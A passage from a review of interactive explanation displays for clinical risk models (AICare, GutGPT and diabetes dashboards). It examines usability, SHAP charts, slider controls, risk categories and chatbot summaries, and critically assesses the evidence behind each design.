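Participants gave AICare an average of 64 out of 100 for usability, which the researchers call marginally acceptable. The average was 72 at a regional hospital but about 55 in two departments of a leading national hospital. In interviews, several people complained that the risk curve became messy or overwhelming when multiple lab values were drawn over it, and a nurse suggested making the main curve more prominent.

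The AICare researchers recommend staged disclosure, in which the first screen shows only the overall trend and the three main risk factors, and everything else opens on request. This fits the preference for a simple default in the sepsis comparison, but they based it on ratings and interviews and have not tested it. A screen limited to three factors could also mislead if a patient's risk came from many small contributions. Prescience's chart avoided this by giving one figure for "everything else", which would add only one line to the first screen.

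Bhattacharya and colleagues instead shortened the first view by limiting the attribution chart to features a patient can change, such as body mass index and physical activity, and dropping others such as age. Four healthcare workers had told them that an earlier dashboard's SHAP charts were too complex and detailed, and had asked to see only the factors that mattered for a patient's risk.

The shorter chart no longer accounts for the whole prediction. If the invented patient's chart kept lactate and dropped creatinine, it would explain 2.25 of the 3.8 units between the baseline and the patient's prediction, and a reader could easily think lactate was the only cause for concern. The same remedy would work here, with one bar for everything the patient can't change.

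Samimi and colleagues first built a chat window that showed charts only when someone asked for them. After two nurses reviewed the prototype, the researchers replaced it with a dashboard with separate panels for charts beside the chat. The nurses also wanted explanations of individual patients rather than of the model in general. Both requests seem sensible, but the opinions of two people are weak evidence for a layout.

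### Which values can be changed

GutGPT's sliders cover vital signs, lab results, medications and more, while the dashboard by Bhattacharya and colleagues only lets users change features that a patient could influence. Features that users can adjust can look like treatment targets, and interviews about this dashboard suggest that some users do see them that way. One participant liked being able to show patients the effect of lower blood sugar because "they can see how it improves their health", although the display showed only that the model's prediction fell.

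GutGPT displays a similarity index, which shows how closely the patient resembles those in the training data, and a histogram for each feature, which marks where the patient's value falls. These could warn a doctor who has set several sliders to a rare combination of values, but Rajashekar and colleagues do not report whether anyone used them that way.

Both diabetes dashboards also suggest changes, so clinicians don't have to search for them. The software generates counterfactuals, leaves out impossible changes such as becoming younger, and marks each suggestion as easier or harder to achieve. For numerical features, Bhattacharya and colleagues count a change of up to 10% as easy and anything larger as difficult.

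That rule uses the percentage change in a value and ignores how hard the change is for the patient. Lowering a body mass index from 37 to 33.3 is a 10% change, so the display would label it easy, although the patient would have to lose a tenth of their weight. Samimi and colleagues improve on this by dividing a large change, such as a fall in body mass index from 37 to 21, into smaller steps and judging each step against medical guidelines.

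The clinicians interviewed about the first dashboard found its suggestions useful but generic. Most relied on their own medical knowledge to decide what to recommend, and they wanted information the model did not use, such as diet and current medication. There were only 11 interviews, mostly with people under 31 who had nursing backgrounds, but they suggest that a list of changes that lower the predicted risk is a poor substitute for a treatment plan.

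AICare has no adjustable values. Its developers plan to add them so that clinicians can change a lab result and see how the risk curve changes. The workload and confidence ratings therefore come from a display with clickable charts and are not evidence about what-if controls.

The GutGPT trial can't show what the sliders contributed, because every team had the same sliders and response curves. Teams of two to four trainees examined a mannequin, read its simulated medical record and decided whether to admit, observe or discharge the "patient". Only some teams, chosen at random, also had the chatbot, so any difference between the groups reflects the chatbot. Measuring the value of the sliders would require another group with only the risk score, or with the score and a fixed chart.

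### How the display reports a change

When a user changes an input, a risk display can show the new risk as a percentage, a category or a position on a curve. Bhattacharya and colleagues used a coloured ring labelled high for a risk above 75%, moderate for 50% to 75%, and low for below 50%. Users saw the exact percentage only when they pointed at the ring.

Categories are quick to read but hide some changes and exaggerate others. With these limits, the invented patient's 69.0% is a moderate risk. Lowering lactate from 4 to 3.5 reduces the risk to 57.4%, but the label stays the same. Lowering lactate from 3.3 to 3.1 reduces the risk only from 52.5% to 47.5%, but the ring turns from orange to green. A clinician who watched only the colour would conclude that the first change did nothing and the second made the patient safe.

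A clinician shown a risk percentage may not know whether a change in it matters for the decision. GutGPT's chatbot therefore adds a category from clinical guidelines. It labels patients "very low risk" if their score is below a threshold, set so that 99% of those who will need treatment or die score at or above it. The guidelines recommend identifying very-low-risk patients because they can go home.

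The threshold for very low risk has to be strict to miss so few patients. At a second hospital, only 33% of the patients who turned out not to need treatment fell below it. A doctor could therefore move a slider and see the predicted risk fall sharply, even though the guidelines would still not call the patient very low risk. Showing the risk percentage and the category together would make this clear.

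GutGPT also plots the risk as a curve. Nine of the 31 trainees said in interviews that they found the graphs hard to interpret. An emergency doctor compared using the dashboard to looking at the engine of a newly bought car without knowing how it runs, and another trainee could not work out how to use it in time. According to Rajashekar and colleagues, teams ignored the dashboard in many of the simulated cases.

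The clinicians in the earlier study of static risk curves could read such graphs well, but they had no other task, while the trainees at Yale had to examine a patient and make a decision. GutGPT also offered three kinds of curve that looked similar. The first was the patient's own response curve. The second, a partial dependence plot, averages such curves over many patients. The third, an accumulated local effects plot, adds up average changes over small ranges of a feature, using only patients whose values lie in each range, which avoids many impossible combinations of values. A doctor in a hurry is unlikely to tell the three apart, and the response curve alone would probably have been enough for a decision about one patient.

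Clinicians also have to discover that they can change a value. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked 11 people whether their first prototype could show what would happen if a patient's blood sugar were below 6 instead of 7.5. Five answered correctly, and all five had used the patient summary, where charts compared the patient's values with everyone else's. The question tested whether people found the control, not whether they understood the model. The researchers then added icons and other cues, and made the attribution chart adjustable because participants had asked for that.

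### Opening the detail

In AICare, clicking a risk factor plots its history over the risk curve, and pointing at a visit shows the exact risk and lab values for that date. One kidney doctor said this made everything clear at a glance and increased her trust.

The researchers studied screen recordings from 12 participants to see who used these features. The nine they classed as senior pointed at the curve more often than the three they classed as junior (an average of 2.1 versus 0.6). Seniors also moved more often between the patient's history and current state (1.7 versus 0.4) and paged further through the list of risk factors (2.0 versus 0.9). All three differences were statistically significant.

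In the study's interpretation, senior clinicians questioned the model's reasoning, while juniors used the display to structure their own analysis. Some interviews support this. A resident said he looked first at the overall curve to judge the patient's risk. A chief physician described using the tool as "a process of verification and comparison" with her own thinking.

Two of the three juniors were probably not beginners. The researchers define juniors as people with up to five years of experience, but only one listed participant at the hospital where all three worked fits that definition. The other two had more experience and may have been the hospital's two nurses, each with 11 to 15 years, which would match the group sizes. The recordings may therefore show a difference between doctors and nurses, or just the habits of three people. The fall in accuracy among "juniors" comes from the same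 three people.

Clinicians who interact more with a display do not necessarily check its explanations more carefully. In the Karlsruhe experiment, the more active students understood the model no better. A study could test the AICare interpretation by planting errors in some patients' explanations and counting how many clinicians find them.

The interviews show how clinicians responded to the details they opened. One doctor, who usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, saw that the model gave weight to sodium and a hormone that regulates calcium, and said this "opened up my thinking". Another distrusted the model because it emphasised a marker of kidney function in a way that contradicted what she knew. Either reaction could be right, but the researchers did not check whether the doctors accepted sound reasons more often than faulty ones.

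A display can group related features and hide the individual ones until the clinician clicks. AICare sorts its risk factors under headings such as routine blood tests. SHAP contributions add up, so a heading can have its own bar showing the total for its features. If the latest lactate contributed 1.4 to the log-odds and the day's highest lactate contributed 0.85, a single lactate bar would show 2.25, and clicking it would show the two parts. But opposing contributions can cancel out. Contributions of 1.5 and −1.4 would leave a bar of only 0.1, making it look as though the model had barely used those features.

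Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) discussed SHAP-based displays with nurses and doctors in children's intensive care for *A Qualitative Research Framework for the Design of User-Centered Displays of Explanations*. The clinicians preferred displays that were easier to process and wanted supporting information to help them interpret the predictions. *VBridge* (2021) presents a display that arranges features in a hierarchy and links them to the underlying patient records, which would let a doctor check whether a surprising lactate value came from one odd blood sample. Its developers tested it through case studies and interviews with four clinicians, so the evidence is expert opinion.

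Some detail may not belong on the bedside display. AICare has a separate view showing how each feature's value relates to its importance and the predicted risk across a sample of patients. Participants rated this view 77 out of 100 for usefulness, compared with 83 for the risk curve. But in interviews they mostly saw it as a research tool, and one obstetrician thought engineers would use it to check the model.

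### Words beside the chart

The simplest text is a fixed note, like the one beside each risk factor in the dashboard by Bhattacharya and colleagues, which compares the patient's value with the recommended range. Participants wanted more text of this kind elsewhere. One looked at a chart of how a measurement varied across all patients and asked, "what does the peak mean?" Participants preferred the patient summary, which contained these charts, for most tasks, but five of the 11 could not correctly say how the patient compared with others.

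Almost half of the participants also had trouble with a chart of the patient's risk over time. The researchers noticed that it was less interactive than the others, and made it highlight risk zones when users pointed at it. But one participant had said, "I need more text and information on this." A caption might have been enough, and the redesign can't show whether the chart needed more interactivity or more explanation.

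Notes about recommended ranges can also seem to contradict the bars they are meant to explain. SHAP compares a patient with a baseline rather than a healthy range, so the invented patient's lactate of 4 had a blue bar when the reference patient's was 5. A note beside the bar would say that 4 is too high. Both would be correct, but a nurse would reasonably think one was a mistake. The note needs to mention the baseline as well as the healthy range.

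In AICare, a language model turns the risk model's main findings into a short written assessment with advice. Clinicians rated this summary 78 out of 100 for usefulness, but their comments in interviews varied widely. One obstetrician called it a "quick consult note", while a chief physician called its suggestions boilerplate. For one patient, the summary flagged a digestive disease even though the record had a zero for that feature. A doctor noticed because the value was also on the screen, and said such contradictions destroyed her trust. The researchers suggest linking each statement in the summary to the data behind it, which would make such errors easier to catch.

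A chatbot can answer a clinician's specific question, but the clinician has to know what to ask. Several GutGPT users were unsure what the chatbot could do, though this became easier with practice. Some typed in lab results that the system had already loaded from the patient's record. Seven of the 31 users thought its answers were too long, and one emergency doctor expected to use it only when unsure about a patient. Not everyone preferred text, and one student trusted numbers more than words.

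Beginners also seemed to treat the chatbot as more of an authority. Nine medical students, but only two residents, described GutGPT as very helpful or as a source of expertise. One student reported adopting its suggestions even when they conflicted with the student's own judgement. Half of the residents who led a team said its recommendations had not affected their decisions. These findings are self-reported, but they are consistent with the sepsis comparison, in which the less-experienced participants followed more of the model's mistakes.

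Samimi and colleagues give the most favourable account of combining charts with conversation. Their chatbot first checks whether a question matches one of its built-in analyses, such as identifying which features mattered most. If so, the software runs that analysis on the risk model. Other questions go to a general language model, along with the patient's values and the contents of the on-screen chart. This makes the language model less likely to invent an answer that the software could have calculated.

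Of the 30 participants, 29 said the chatbot helped them explore and understand the explanations, and 20 said its text clarified the charts. On average, participants rated understandability 3.77 out of 5 for the first task and 4.05 for the last, which focused on the chatbot. Trust rose from 3.37 to 3.88. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and participants had also had more practice with the charts by the last task. The researchers did not report testing whether participants understood the model correctly.

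Participants sent an average of 17 chat messages and used the charts about five times. The tasks told them to use the chatbot, and the researchers excluded people who asked far fewer questions than the others, so these figures don't measure how much participants would choose to use it on a ward.

The display also compares two ranges for each important feature to build trust. The "AI-observed range" covers the middle half of the values among patients who received the same prediction, and the "scientific range" comes from medical literature. Seventeen participants said the overlap increased their trust. But the researchers had tried wider ranges and settled on the middle half partly because it agreed well with the medical ranges, so some of the agreement was built into the display. The AI-observed range also describes only patients who received a given prediction, and does not show how changing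 one patient's value would affect the model's output.

### When to introduce the controls

A cautious hospital could start with a static chart and add sliders once staff are comfortable with it. The GutGPT interviews support this approach. Chan and colleagues gave every team an educational module on AI decision support before the simulated cases, yet many trainees still had no time to learn the dashboard while treating a patient. Trainees who already knew the static chart would have had less to learn.

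However, comfort is a poor sign that people are ready. Clinicians in the intubation survey preferred the chart they misread most often, and practice could make such a mistake a habit. Exploring from the start might help them notice it sooner, as editing the photographs did for some people in the bird study.

The two approaches suit different settings. During training, staff have time to move a slider and ask about results that surprise them, so there is a good case for including the controls from the first session. On the ward, the static view can come first, with the sliders one visible click away. People had trouble finding the controls in the first diabetes prototype, which is a reason not to hide them any deeper.

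None of these teams compared early with late access to the controls. A hospital could test this by giving half its wards the sliders on the first day and the other half a month later, then testing both groups on the same new patients. The test would need to check what staff can correctly predict about the model, because those who received the sliders later might just feel more comfortable with a chart they had been misreading for a month.
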